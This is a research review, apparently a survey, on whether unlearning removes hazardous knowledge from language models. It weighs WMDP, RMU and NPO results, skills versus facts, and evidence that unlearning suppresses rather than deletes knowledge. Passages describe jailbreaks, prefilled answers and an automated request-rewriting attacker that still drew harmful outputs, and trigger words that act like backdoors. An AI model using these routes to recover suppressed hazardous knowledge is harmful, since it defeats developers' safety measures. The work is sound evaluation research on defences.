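RippleBench does not label its questions by whether a developer would want the answers forgotten, so high accuracy near the target can mean that forgetting failed to spread or that it stopped where it should. In one list of neighbours for a virology topic, the sixth article is on the mumps virus and the seventh is on a virus that paralyses bees. A developer removing knowledge of biological weapons would be glad if the model still knew about bee diseases. Some neighbours are unrelated to the target. The nearest article to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name, and the sixth nearest is about blood oranges.

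Keeping the topic the same and changing only the source of the questions would be more informative. This is possible with RippleBench's dataset, which includes 2,466 Wikipedia questions about the target topics, labelled as distance 0. Comparing these with WMDP's questions would show the effect of the source, and comparing them with questions about the nearest neighbours would show the effect of the topic. The main comparison, between WMDP and the nearest neighbours, changes both at once. The paper's discussion of the gap also confusingly uses "distance 0" for the WMDP questions.

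The losses at long distances are uncertain as well. On average, each question appears in the lists for nearly eight target topics. An article ranked 400th for one target may be second for another, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. Some of the loss recorded far from a target may come from articles close to a different one. This makes forgetting seem to spread farther than it does, while easy questions near the target make it seem more local.

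### Text derived from the forget set

Jia and colleagues look for local forgetting in sentences instead of questions. Their test sentences are rephrased forget sentences, which they select with the help of a copy of the original model trained on the forget set. They keep a sentence $x$ if it meets three conditions:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(x)-p_{\text{orig}}(x)>\tau_1,\qquad d(x)>1.5\,\bar d,\qquad p_{\text{orig}}(x)>\tau_2$$

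The copy gives the sentence probability $p_{\text{copy}}$, and the original model gives it $p_{\text{orig}}$. The sentence's average distance from the 100 nearest forget sentences is $d(x)$, and $\bar d$ is the same average for a typical forget sentence. The gain in probability links the sentence to the forget set, the distance rules out near-duplicates of forget sentences, and the minimum probability filters out gibberish.

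They used NPO and RMU to unlearn three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and WMDP's biology material) from each of three language models. This gave 18 unlearned models, each tested with seven measures of forgetting, for 126 comparisons. They call a comparison inconsistent if the average scores for the derived sentences and the forget set differ by more than half a standard deviation. Seventy-seven comparisons (61.1%) were inconsistent. The table breaks down the results by forget set.

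| Forget set | Derived text less forgotten | Derived text more forgotten | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |

About half of the inconsistent results come from the novel. For WMDP biology, the derived text looked clearly less forgotten in 15 of 42 comparisons (36%), so the result for hazardous knowledge is much more mixed than the overall result.

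In their first experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 12 novels and fan fiction based on them, then made it unlearn one of the novels. Fan fiction sentences seemed less forgotten the farther they were from that novel in embedding space. But the model had learned the fan fiction directly, so it could still assign those sentences high probability without remembering the novel. The later tests on the novel may have the same problem, because they also seem to use a model trained on the fan fiction.

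A larger problem is that none of the seven measures tests whether the model can state a fact. They mostly depend on how probable a sentence is under the model or how easily the model can reproduce it, and a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, training on accounts of the Challenger disaster would raise the probability of a sentence about spectators watching the shuttle climb. That probability could stay high even if the model could no longer give the date, identify the failed seal or state that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

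The WMDP results depended on the measure. The derived text appeared less forgotten than the forget set in all six models when measured by plain likelihood, but more forgotten in all six when measured by the zlib ratio, which divides likelihood by a measure of how well the sentence compresses. Since the models and sentences were the same, at least one measure must be affected by the style of the text as well as by the model's knowledge.

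Jia and colleagues also do not subtract the original model's scores from those of the unlearned models, and they chose derived sentences to which the original model already assigned fairly high probability. Part of the gap may therefore have existed before unlearning.

In another, more useful test, they varied the required distance between the derived sentences and the forget set. On Llama-3, the gap was generally small at the shortest distance and grew with distance on most measures. This resembles RippleBench's finding that unlearning has less effect farther from the target, although here too some of the trend may reflect differences that already existed between the sentences before unlearning.

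### Biology from Wikipedia

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove knowledge of biology as a whole. Their forget set was Wikipedia articles from four broad categories and their subcategories, and their retain set was articles on history, physics and philosophy. They left irrelevant pages in the forget set, such as biographies of biologists, to see whether unlearning would work with messy data. They tested ten MMLU subjects, including anatomy, nutrition, human aging and professional medicine as well as biology.

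They compared RMU with LLMU, a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. I calculated the table's share of questions answered from the two accuracies they report.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 64.6% | 99% | 65.1% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 7.4% | 16% | 47.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 9.7% | 25% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.6% | 100% | 69.6% |
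| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 11.7% | 20% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 13.6% | 40% | 34.2% |

Doshi and Stickland don't give separate scores for the ten subjects, but the averages are so low that most of the scores must have fallen sharply. With an average of 13.6%, at most two subjects could have stayed above 50%. Unlearning therefore lowered scores on medical exams as well as biology exams, even though the developers had only targeted biology. The retain set contained nothing about medicine, so training did little to preserve that knowledge.

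The scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the unlearned models usually gave no usable answer. When the LLMU models did answer, they were right about half the time. RMU lowered this accuracy further, which is another sign that it may remove knowledge more thoroughly than gradient ascent. The comparison is rough because the questions a model still answers may be the easier ones.

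Doshi and Stickland recovered part of the lost accuracy by changing the prompt. They tried worked examples, translations and rewordings, and the best of these raised the scores to between 26% and 40%. The models had originally scored 65% and 70%, so the spread of unlearning to related facts was not just an effect of how the questions were asked.

Doshi and Stickland tuned each method until accuracy on the target exams fell below 20%, so the low scores partly reflect how they chose the models. Accuracy on the other MMLU subjects is more informative. On Llama, the average fell from 64.1% to 60.7% with LLMU and to 54.6% with RMU. The forgetting was broad but didn't destroy the model's general knowledge. Nobody checked which exam answers appeared in the Wikipedia articles, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss involved facts absent from the corpus.

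### From biology and cybersecurity to chemistry

WMDP's questions on hazardous chemistry test transfer at a greater distance, because Li and colleagues trained CUT only on biology and cybersecurity texts. Chemistry accuracy fell from 44.2% to 40.5% on Zephyr and from 54.4% to 50.2% on Yi, while biology accuracy fell by 36 points on Zephyr and 45 on Yi. The transfer ratio from biology to chemistry is therefore only about 0.1.

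Even that may overstate the spread. With about 400 chemistry questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. General damage to the model could also explain the loss, particularly on Yi, where accuracy fell by 4.2 points on chemistry and 3.9 on all of MMLU. Two older methods, LLMU and SSD, lowered Zephyr's chemistry score by 5 and 8 points, but they also lowered its MMLU score by 13 and 17.

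CUT thus removed harmless introductory virology and left most of the hazardous chemistry. Forgetting spread within a subject, whether or not the facts were dangerous, but mostly did not reach other subjects. These results give no sign that a model trained to forget two kinds of dangerous knowledge learns to forget dangerous knowledge in general.

### How far the results agree

Most of the findings are consistent with forgetting that weakens with distance from the forget texts. The private questions and the virology exam are close to WMDP's papers, and accuracy on both fell to near chance. College biology and chemistry are farther away, and accuracy on them fell little. RippleBench found the same general pattern with a different set of questions. However, the studies have no common scale of distance, so an article can be the nearest neighbour in RippleBench and still have less in common with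 the forget texts than a virology exam does.

Differences in training explain some of the remaining disagreement. Gradient difference caused widespread losses in RippleBench, yet did worse than RMU on related forget texts in Deeb and Roger's comparison. These results are compatible because Deeb and Roger excluded models with large losses on retained questions. Rinberg and colleagues also found that methods that forget more strongly near the target tend to cause larger losses far from it. A method can therefore appear to generalize well only because the developer applied it more strongly. The choice of retain set matters too, since Doshi and Stickland's models lost medical knowledge when the retain texts covered only history, physics and philosophy.

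The virology result is harder to reconcile with RippleBench's explanation of its gap. If unlearning removed only exact items or particular phrasings, scores on an independently written introductory exam should have been largely unaffected. Averaging might explain the difference, because RippleBench combines 584 topics, and accuracy could have fallen sharply on virology but not on other topics. The unlearning method may also explain it, since the MMLU results come from CUT, which RippleBench did not test.

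None of these experiments sorted the test questions by whether the forget corpus states the answer, so they don't show how much of the loss in virology, or on Doshi and Stickland's biology exams, involved facts missing from that corpus. A researcher could test this by taking one unlearned model, picking virology questions of similar difficulty from MMLU and RippleBench, and searching the forget corpus for each answer. If accuracy fell as far on questions whose answers were missing as on the rest, the case for broad forgetting within a subject would be much stronger.

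## Procedures and skills

Suppose an archivist is looking for the Challenger break-up on film. It is a fact that the break-up came 73 seconds after liftoff, and counting forward 1,752 frames from liftoff, at 24 frames a second, is a procedure for finding it. If the shuttle is still intact at that frame, the archivist needs a model with the skill to work out what went wrong. Such a model would identify the frame rate as a possible cause. If the camera ran at 30 frames a second, 1,752 frames cover only 58 seconds, and the archivist should count to 2,190. A model could recite the original steps without being able to solve this problem.

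Stating a rule and following it are also separate abilities in language models. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) gives a model a new rule with one to three examples, then 15 misleading turns of conversation, and then scores only its first attempt at a new problem. The paper reports that current models are strong on declarative knowledge (facts they can state) but often revert to trained behavior when a new rule conflicts with it.

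### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognize it. It doesn't have to put steps in order, identify a missing step, or adapt the steps when something goes wrong.

Multiple-choice tests can be misleading even for facts. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the models on WMDP with both multiple-choice and written answers. NPO and RMU looked about equally successful on multiple choice, with accuracies of 28% and 27%. But 16% of the RMU model's written answers contained the correct answer, compared with 2% for NPO and 70% for the original model. NPO's low score partly reflects damage to the model's writing. In one example, the NPO model only repeated a meaningless string.

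The 16% for RMU doesn't prove that knowledge survived, either. In the example Fan and colleagues print, the prompt for a written answer still lists the four choices, so a model could sometimes guess correctly. A short written answer also still tests facts rather than skills.

Developers have tests that come closer to practical work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses separate tests for biology knowledge, for finding errors in laboratory protocols and for hands-on troubleshooting. One of them, ProtocolQA, uses multiple choice to test part of the skill of fixing a protocol. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), each of the test's 82 questions presents a published protocol with an error added and an experiment that has gone wrong, and asks which step to change.

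TroubleshootingBench asks for short written answers about procedures that aren't available online. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), experts wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols. The 80th percentile score among 12 human experts with PhDs was only 36.4%. For cybersecurity, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles, and Intercode, in which a model runs code, gets the result and tries again.

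Researchers could run any of these tests on a model before and after it unlearns hazardous knowledge, but there seem to be no published results of this kind. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether unlearning removes hazardous procedures. It consists mostly of multiple-choice scores and counts of how often a model gives a harmful answer.

### Removing the parts to remove the whole

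WMDP leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, so its value as a guide to unlearning depends on an argument about how that knowledge relates to the knowledge it does test. Li and colleagues describe three relations:

- A precursor comes earlier in a line of research. They expect that unlearning it will also remove much of the more dangerous work that builds on it.
- A neighbour lies close to the boundary of what is too sensitive to publish. They use it as an approximation of what lies beyond the boundary.
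- A component is one of several things that a weapon requires. They expect that removing knowledge of components will reduce the danger of the whole.

The precursor argument fits a student better than a language model. A student usually has to learn the earlier work to understand the later work, but a model may have read about both and stored them separately. If an archive's catalogue stated that Challenger broke up 1,752 frames after liftoff, a model could remember that number after forgetting the 73-second figure used to calculate it.

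For neighbouring facts, the argument rests on correlation, supported by the test on private biology questions. Li and colleagues conclude from this test that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. But the private questions are also multiple choice, so the test shows a loss of measured knowledge but doesn't show what the models could help someone do.

The component argument is the strongest in principle, because a procedure fails if one essential part is missing. But both the user and the model must lack that part. The archivist may be able to supply the 73-second figure, or the model may infer it from the two clock times. The archivist can also do without the number and play the film until the shuttle breaks apart.

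A simple model shows how much these other routes matter. Let $p$ be the chance that the model states a component, $i$ that it can infer it, $u$ that the user already has it or can look it up, and $s$ that a substitute works. If these are independent, the chance that the component is available in some form is

$$a = 1-(1-p)(1-i)(1-u)(1-s)$$

Suppose unlearning cuts $p$ from 0.9 to 0.05, while $i$, $u$ and $s$ are each 0.3. Then $a$ falls from 0.97 to 0.67. For a procedure with five such components, the chance of having all of them is $a^5$, which falls from 84% to 14%. This is a substantial reduction, but an evaluator who tested only the model's knowledge would estimate the chance at practically zero ($0.05^5$). The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. A user who can supply one component can probably supply others, which would raise the chance above 14%.

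### Unseen harmful requests

A developer can also train a model on examples of harmful answers, rather than remove components, and test it on requests that were not in the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* with a method called Safe Unlearning, which builds on NPO but was developed by a different group. They took 200 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, trained on a random 100 and tested on the other 100. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

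For each training request $x$, they had a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_s$. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_h(x,y_h)+\gamma L_r(x,y_s)+L_g$$

$L_h$ is a form of the NPO loss and makes the harmful answer less probable. $L_r$ makes the refusal more probable, and $L_g$ preserves normal answers on 1,000 ordinary conversations. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the refusals and ordinary conversations alone.

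The table gives the percentage of requests, combined with ten handwritten jailbreaks, that produced an answer a classifier judged harmful. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model and training | Trained requests | Unseen requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 73.2 | 74.2 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals only | 23.2 | 27.3 | 5.6 |
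| Mistral-7B, RMU | 9.7 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Safe Unlearning | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 65.4 | 67.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals only | 56.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safe Unlearning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 29.6 |

Safe Unlearning worked almost as well on unseen requests as on trained ones. On Mistral, the transfer ratio we compute from the drops in harmful answers is 1.01 for Safe Unlearning and 0.94 for refusal training, which does not try to remove any knowledge. A model can learn to refuse a whole kind of request from 100 examples, so a high transfer ratio here is not evidence that the model has lost the ability to answer.

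There is better evidence that Safe Unlearning does more than teach refusals. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen requests, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$. On Llama, perplexity was 1.71 without a defence, 1.74 after refusal training and about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. Refusal training therefore left the harmful text almost as probable as before, once an answer had begun. This also shows in the jailbreak that starts the model's answer for it. It succeeded on 88% of unseen requests after refusal training and on none after Safe Unlearning.

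However, a model can give a text a low probability and still retain the information that the text contains. Part of the change affected stock openings. In one harmful context, the probability of beginning with a phrase such as "Here are some" fell from 23% to almost zero, while the probability of a similar opening to a question about business etiquette stayed at 93%. The model could still produce the phrase but had stopped using it in harmful contexts. It may also have retained some of the more specific content that it stopped producing there.

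Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 harmless questions about subjects close to the unlearned answers, such as how cash machines work. The Llama models gave useful answers to 97% of them and the Mistral models to 99%. This is good for ordinary users, but it means the models kept much of the background knowledge. By WMDP's component argument, a user could collect harmless pieces from such a model and put them together.

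The classifier can't distinguish refusal from inability, because it labels refusals, gibberish and failed attempts to help all as safe. It also doesn't check whether a harmful answer would have worked. The high refusal rate on harmless requests suggests that at least part of the effect on Llama is a broader tendency to refuse.

Even after Safe Unlearning, another language model that kept rewriting the requests obtained harmful answers to 26% of unseen requests on Mistral and 15% on Llama. Many of the successful requests were open-ended, such as requests for a persuasive article supporting a false or hateful claim. Persuasive writing is a general skill with many legitimate uses, and Zhang and colleagues note that the relevant knowledge can't be erased because there are too many ways to write such an article.

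Later work has mostly used the same kind of measurement. *SafeLLM* (2025) reports fewer successful attacks than Safe Unlearning on every model and attack it tested, and very large drops in the probability of harmful text. But its tests after unlearning reuse the same categories of jailbreak and also measure the model's output.

A method designed for knowledge may also do little to a behaviour. When *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* applied its objective for hazardous knowledge to toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. A separate objective, aimed at signs of toxicity in several layers of the model, reduced it by 6–24%. RMU did much better on the harmful requests in the table above, so the small drop in toxicity can't be simply because RMU-like methods work only on facts. A model that produces fewer insults may also still be able to write them.

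### Outdated programming functions

Computer code offers a harmless way to study procedures. Programmers rely on libraries of ready-made functions, and a library's developers mark some functions as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them. In the Python library PyTorch, for example, torch.linalg.norm replaces torch.norm, but models trained on old code keep suggesting torch.norm.

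Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tested eight unlearning methods on three small code models. They collected unfinished pieces of real code and kept those that the original model completed with the deprecated function in at least one of five attempts. They used half for unlearning and held out the other half. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of completions, and the last is the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a test of writing short working programs.

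| Method | Old function, training code | Old function, held-out code | New function, held-out code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 | 33.9 | 20.0 | 51.8 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 5.1 | 35.8 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 12.9 | 28.1 | 53.1 |
| SimNPO | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 41.5 |
| Random labels | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

Forgetting carried over completely to new code, with a transfer ratio between 0.99 and 1.03 on all three models for gradient difference. But the held-out code tests the same deprecated functions in new surroundings, so this is closer to a test of rewording than of new facts. Nobody checked whether unlearning torch.norm makes a model avoid another deprecated function that was not in the unlearning data.

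A procedural test needs controls because unlearning can also damage the model's general skill. The random-label method, which trains the model to complete the code with unrelated text, removed the old functions most thoroughly, but the model could hardly program afterward. With gradient difference, the model stopped using particular tools but kept its general skill.

Gradient difference also gives an example of one component replacing another. After one model lost the old function, it used the new one much more often, partly because some of the retain examples contained the new function. On the other two models, use of the new function rose by less than three points on held-out code. Liu and colleagues also point out that a programmer can often reach the same goal through entirely different functions. To stop a model from carrying out a procedure in any way, a developer would have to make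 it unlearn these alternatives too.

The averages do not show the large differences between libraries. On Qwen's training code, gradient difference cut the use of deprecated PyTorch functions from 34% to 6%, but it cut the use of deprecated SciPy functions only from 32% to 19%. Since the benchmark measures only what the models write, a model that no longer suggests torch.norm may still be able to explain it or repair a program that uses it.

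### Why skills are hard to split

A tester can divide independent facts into two sets so that neither can be inferred from the other, but this is rarely possible with skills. A child who practises long division on 50 problems gets better at the next 50, because all of them use the same method. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out capabilities for this reason, and give coding as an example of one that is hard to split into independent halves.

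When questions share a method, as WMDP's code-reading questions do, it is hard to tell whether forgetting has spread between them. Recovery is just as hard to interpret. If a model unlearns division, practises on half of the problems and recovers on the other half, it may have regained a hidden skill or learned division again. If it recovered much faster than a model that had never learned division could learn it, that would suggest some of the skill had remained. But a model for this comparison is expensive to make when the skill appears throughout ordinary training data.

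Splitting by procedure is more promising than splitting by problem. A tester could list the steps in each procedure and keep procedures that share steps on the same side of the split. This would separate specialized steps, but general ones such as multiplying, measuring and checking a result occur in almost every procedure. If control tasks confirmed that the model could still do the general steps, the test would show whether forgetting spreads between specialized procedures.

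The overall score on WMDP's first cybersecurity test is also hard to interpret, because about half the questions test skills. Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% before unlearning. It could have reached that score with no measurable skill, by guessing on every skill question and getting about 60% of the others right. Li and colleagues don't report scores for the two kinds of question separately, so the fall to 24.9% after unlearning doesn't show whether the model lost any ability to read code.

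## Why forgetting spreads, and whether the spread removes anything

After CUT training on research papers, Zephyr-7B failed an introductory virology exam but kept nearly all of its college biology score. Neither exam appears in the training objective, so the difference must come from how the model stores and retrieves facts. The two main explanations are topic recognition and shared features. In the first, the model learns to detect text that resembles the forget corpus and disrupts its output there. In the second, the model uses some of the same internal features to recall many facts, so damaging one fact also damages others.

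The two explanations predict different losses among held-out facts. Which one is correct is also relevant to whether unlearning removes any knowledge, since a model whose output is only disrupted still has the knowledge in its weights.

### What each explanation predicts

Unlearning could instead delete fact by fact, erasing each fact in the forget data from where the model stores it and erasing nothing else. If the facts are independent, no other fact changes and the transfer ratio is 0. The loss of introductory virology is hard to explain this way.

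Topic recognition is easiest to write down for RMU. If $h(x)$ is the original model's activation on a text $x$, a model that worked purely by recognition would have roughly

$$h'(x)=h(x)+g(x)\,c\,u$$

where $c\,u$ is RMU's large random vector and $g(x)$ is close to 1 for text that resembles the forget corpus and close to 0 for other text. No individual fact appears in the formula. A question about Challenger's booster seal fails if it sounds enough like the corpus, even if the corpus never mentions the seal. Forgetting spreads exactly as far as recognition does, and a corpus of bare keywords might work almost as well as full texts.

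Under shared features, the spread depends on how much two facts overlap inside the model. The gradient of a fact's error lists how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to raise the error $L_f$ on a listed fact, the error $L_h$ on a held-out fact changes by about

$$\Delta L_h\approx\eta\,\nabla L_h\cdot\nabla L_f$$

A positive product makes the held-out fact harder to recall, a negative product makes it easier to recall, and a product of zero leaves it unaffected. Fact-by-fact deletion would require a product of zero for every other fact.

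| Explanation | Another fact in the same field | Harmless question in the field's vocabulary | Unrelated fact that overlaps inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact deletion | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Topic recognition | Lost if the question sounds like the topic | Lost | Kept |
| Shared features | Lost in proportion to the overlap | Kept unless its answer overlaps | Lost |

### Evidence for topic recognition

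The most direct evidence comes from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 research note led by Andy Arditi. Arditi compared the activations of the original Zephyr with those of its RMU version and found that, on hazardous prompts, the RMU version's activations suddenly became much larger at the layer RMU targets. He roughly summarizes the RMU model as adding a large random vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing.

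When Arditi blocked the noise, the model mostly wrote coherent text again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions (roughly 23 of 32.5 points, by the WMDP paper's figures) and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity (roughly 7 of 15.8 points). Noise therefore explains most of the loss in biology but less than half of the loss in cybersecurity.

Arditi suggests that the rest comes from neurons that used to help the model answer hazardous questions. RMU changes what these neurons write into the model but not what they respond to, so they still react to hazardous text but produce noise instead of their old contribution. Preliminary checks were inconclusive. If the idea is right, the two explanations partly overlap, because the detector consists of features that the model once used for the topic. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh,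 2026) reports a finding consistent with this in a different model, Gemma-2-2B, where the noise signal draws on the model's own features for the topic, such as one for words related to infectious diseases.

A detector should also raise false alarms. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single word from the forget set, when it appears in a harmless question, can disrupt an unlearned model's answer. They compare such words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. For example, a model unlearned with RMU answered SUITE's questions about the Dodge Challenger with gibberish.

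Dang and colleagues argue that preference methods such as NPO have the same weakness. If random noise with variance $\mu$ disturbs the internal representation of a forget text, the expected error on that text becomes approximately

$$L+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ sums the curvature of the error in every direction. Under their assumptions the sum is positive, so adding noise raises the error, which is also what NPO does. They conclude that NPO can be viewed as adding noise. But two methods can raise the same error in different ways, and the approximation holds only for small noise that averages to zero. RMU pushes activations toward a large, fixed vector. The case for a topic detector is therefore much stronger for RMU than for methods that work on the output.

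### Evidence for shared features

Topic recognition alone would not explain why unlearning some people or places can damage knowledge of unlisted ones that seem unrelated. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. They measured how closely a model's internal representations of different entities align, then unlearned entities that overlapped strongly with others left off the list. A judge model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1. On average, scores for the unlisted entities fell by 0.331, compared with 0.052 when they unlearned the same number of random entities. Scores for a separate group of general entities fell by 0.082.

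In the general-knowledge test on Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the score by 0.453 for listed entities and 0.344 for the overlapping unlisted ones, a transfer ratio of 0.76. In a test with medical terms, the unlisted terms lost slightly more than the listed ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues selected pairs with very high overlap, so these numbers don't describe a typical held-out fact. The researchers also matched the random requests by size, not by how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities, so part of the difference could come from stronger unlearning. Still, the result suggests that subject labels are a poor way to predict which facts a model will forget.

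Rinberg and colleagues suggest that some of these links may arise because the same texts often mention both researchers, so training could suppress knowledge of the two together even if their work is unrelated. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses standard interpretability tools to look for the features behind particular TOFU authors. Removing the features they found damaged knowledge of the retained authors almost as much as knowledge of the forgotten ones, which is a sign that the two groups share features.

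In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of gradients directly. They taught Llama-3.2-3B personal details from the emails of the energy company Enron, then made it unlearn 20% of them. Before unlearning, the model gave 14.5% of the details when asked. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it gave 0.49% of the details in the forget data and 0.43% of those outside it, a transfer ratio of almost exactly 1.

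Chen and colleagues then looked for what predicted the loss of each unlisted detail. How well connected a person was in the email network did not predict it (correlation −0.05), and similarity between the model's activations predicted it only weakly (at most 0.36). The product of gradients in the formula above predicted it much better, with correlations of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

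This supports the formula, but it doesn't explain why the gradients were similar. Every question in the Enron test follows one template, a request for a certain type of detail about a certain person. The model may have learned to stop answering requests of that kind, which would be a form of recognition. Shared wording also makes gradients similar, as with Sondej and Yang's sentences about Paris and Madrid. In a clean test of shared features, the question about each fact would have a different form.

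### The retraining test

Neither explanation settles whether the information has left the weights. A model that no longer states a fact may have lost it (removal) or may still contain it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out (suppression). Deeb and Roger define removal with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the method has removed the answer when

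$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data reflected that, the weights after perfect removal would not differ from the real ones in any predictable way, and nobody could tell from them which year was correct. The definition applies only to answers that people can't realistically guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out the year 1000, but not to distinguish 1948 from 1949.

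Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, but accuracy gives a lower bound. For two equally likely answers, someone who uses the weights and is right a fraction $p$ of the time shows that

$$I\geq1+p\log_2p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a method extracts the answer with 90% accuracy, the weights must contain at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to answer the question. At 50% accuracy, this lower bound is zero, which is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it, because a better method might still extract the answer.

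The test starts with independent facts that the model knows. Deeb and Roger unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, the retraining can't teach the model the remaining answers. If accuracy on that fifth rises, the information was still in the weights. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model, and using independent facts guards against this.

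Three of the four datasets test knowledge from the original training: the years of major 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP-Deduped, a filtered version of WMDP. The fourth is their set of invented birthdays. For each dataset, they ran unlearning on ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the test would not depend on a single format. Besides gradient difference and RMU, they tried training the model on wrong answers.

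They report the result as

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

where both accuracies are for the untouched fifth. For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This ratio doesn't subtract guessing, so it flatters recovery a little. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, or about 80% of what it knew above chance. A model with nothing left would still have a rate of 38%. Even with this correction, most of the information had survived.

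Unlearning more aggressively didn't help much. On the historical years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. Retraining also brought back most of the lost accuracy on the RMU version of Zephyr that the WMDP team had released. Arditi examined this model, so at least some of the loss that remained after Arditi blocked the noise was probably suppression too.

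The test shows that recovery spreads, but not that forgetting does, because the fifth of the facts left out of retraining was also part of the forget data. If unlearning had deleted each fact separately, retraining on the others could not have restored that fifth. The facts must have been inaccessible for a common reason, which could be a detector that retraining switched off or damage to shared features that retraining repaired.

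Other studies also suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than deleting it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traces how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Unlearning tended to create neurons that suppress the answer, while the neurons that supported it stayed largely intact. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and, for most of them, could restore much of the forgotten information.

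### Invented birthdays and levels of hiding

The invented birthdays were an exception. Recovery was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, this corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 35%, close to the 31% reached by a model that had never learned them. These two methods may therefore have removed the information.

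Deeb and Roger suspect that teaching a model facts in a short extra round of training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. This seems more likely than another explanation, that training can remove random birthdays separately because they have no connection to anything else the model knows. The exact year of a historical event is also fairly isolated, but those years came back.

The test could also fail because retraining might work only when a model suppresses facts coarsely, for instance by refusing to give anyone's birthday. Retraining it on some birthdays would then bring back all of them. If the model instead withheld only particular people's birthdays, retraining on some of those might not bring back the others.

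To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays but not others'. They first taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until its accuracy reached 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still contained the information. The retain set was other people's birthdays, which forced the model to distinguish between names. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget but was still 82% on the others. Retraining on four fifths of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the remaining fifth to 83%.

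So the test can find birthdays that are known to be hidden, even when the hiding is fine. This makes the low recovery after ordinary gradient difference stronger evidence of removal, but not proof, because the researchers had put the hidden information in one half of the model, and ordinary training might scatter it. They acknowledge that the test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

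Whether hiding is coarse or fine also affects held-out facts. A model that hides all birthdays will withhold even those missing from its forget corpus, while a model that hides only the birthdays of people on a list won't. Retain examples close to the forget data push a model toward fine hiding. They protect neighbouring knowledge that the developer wants to keep, but they also make forgetting less likely to reach a dangerous fact that nobody listed.

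### Connected facts

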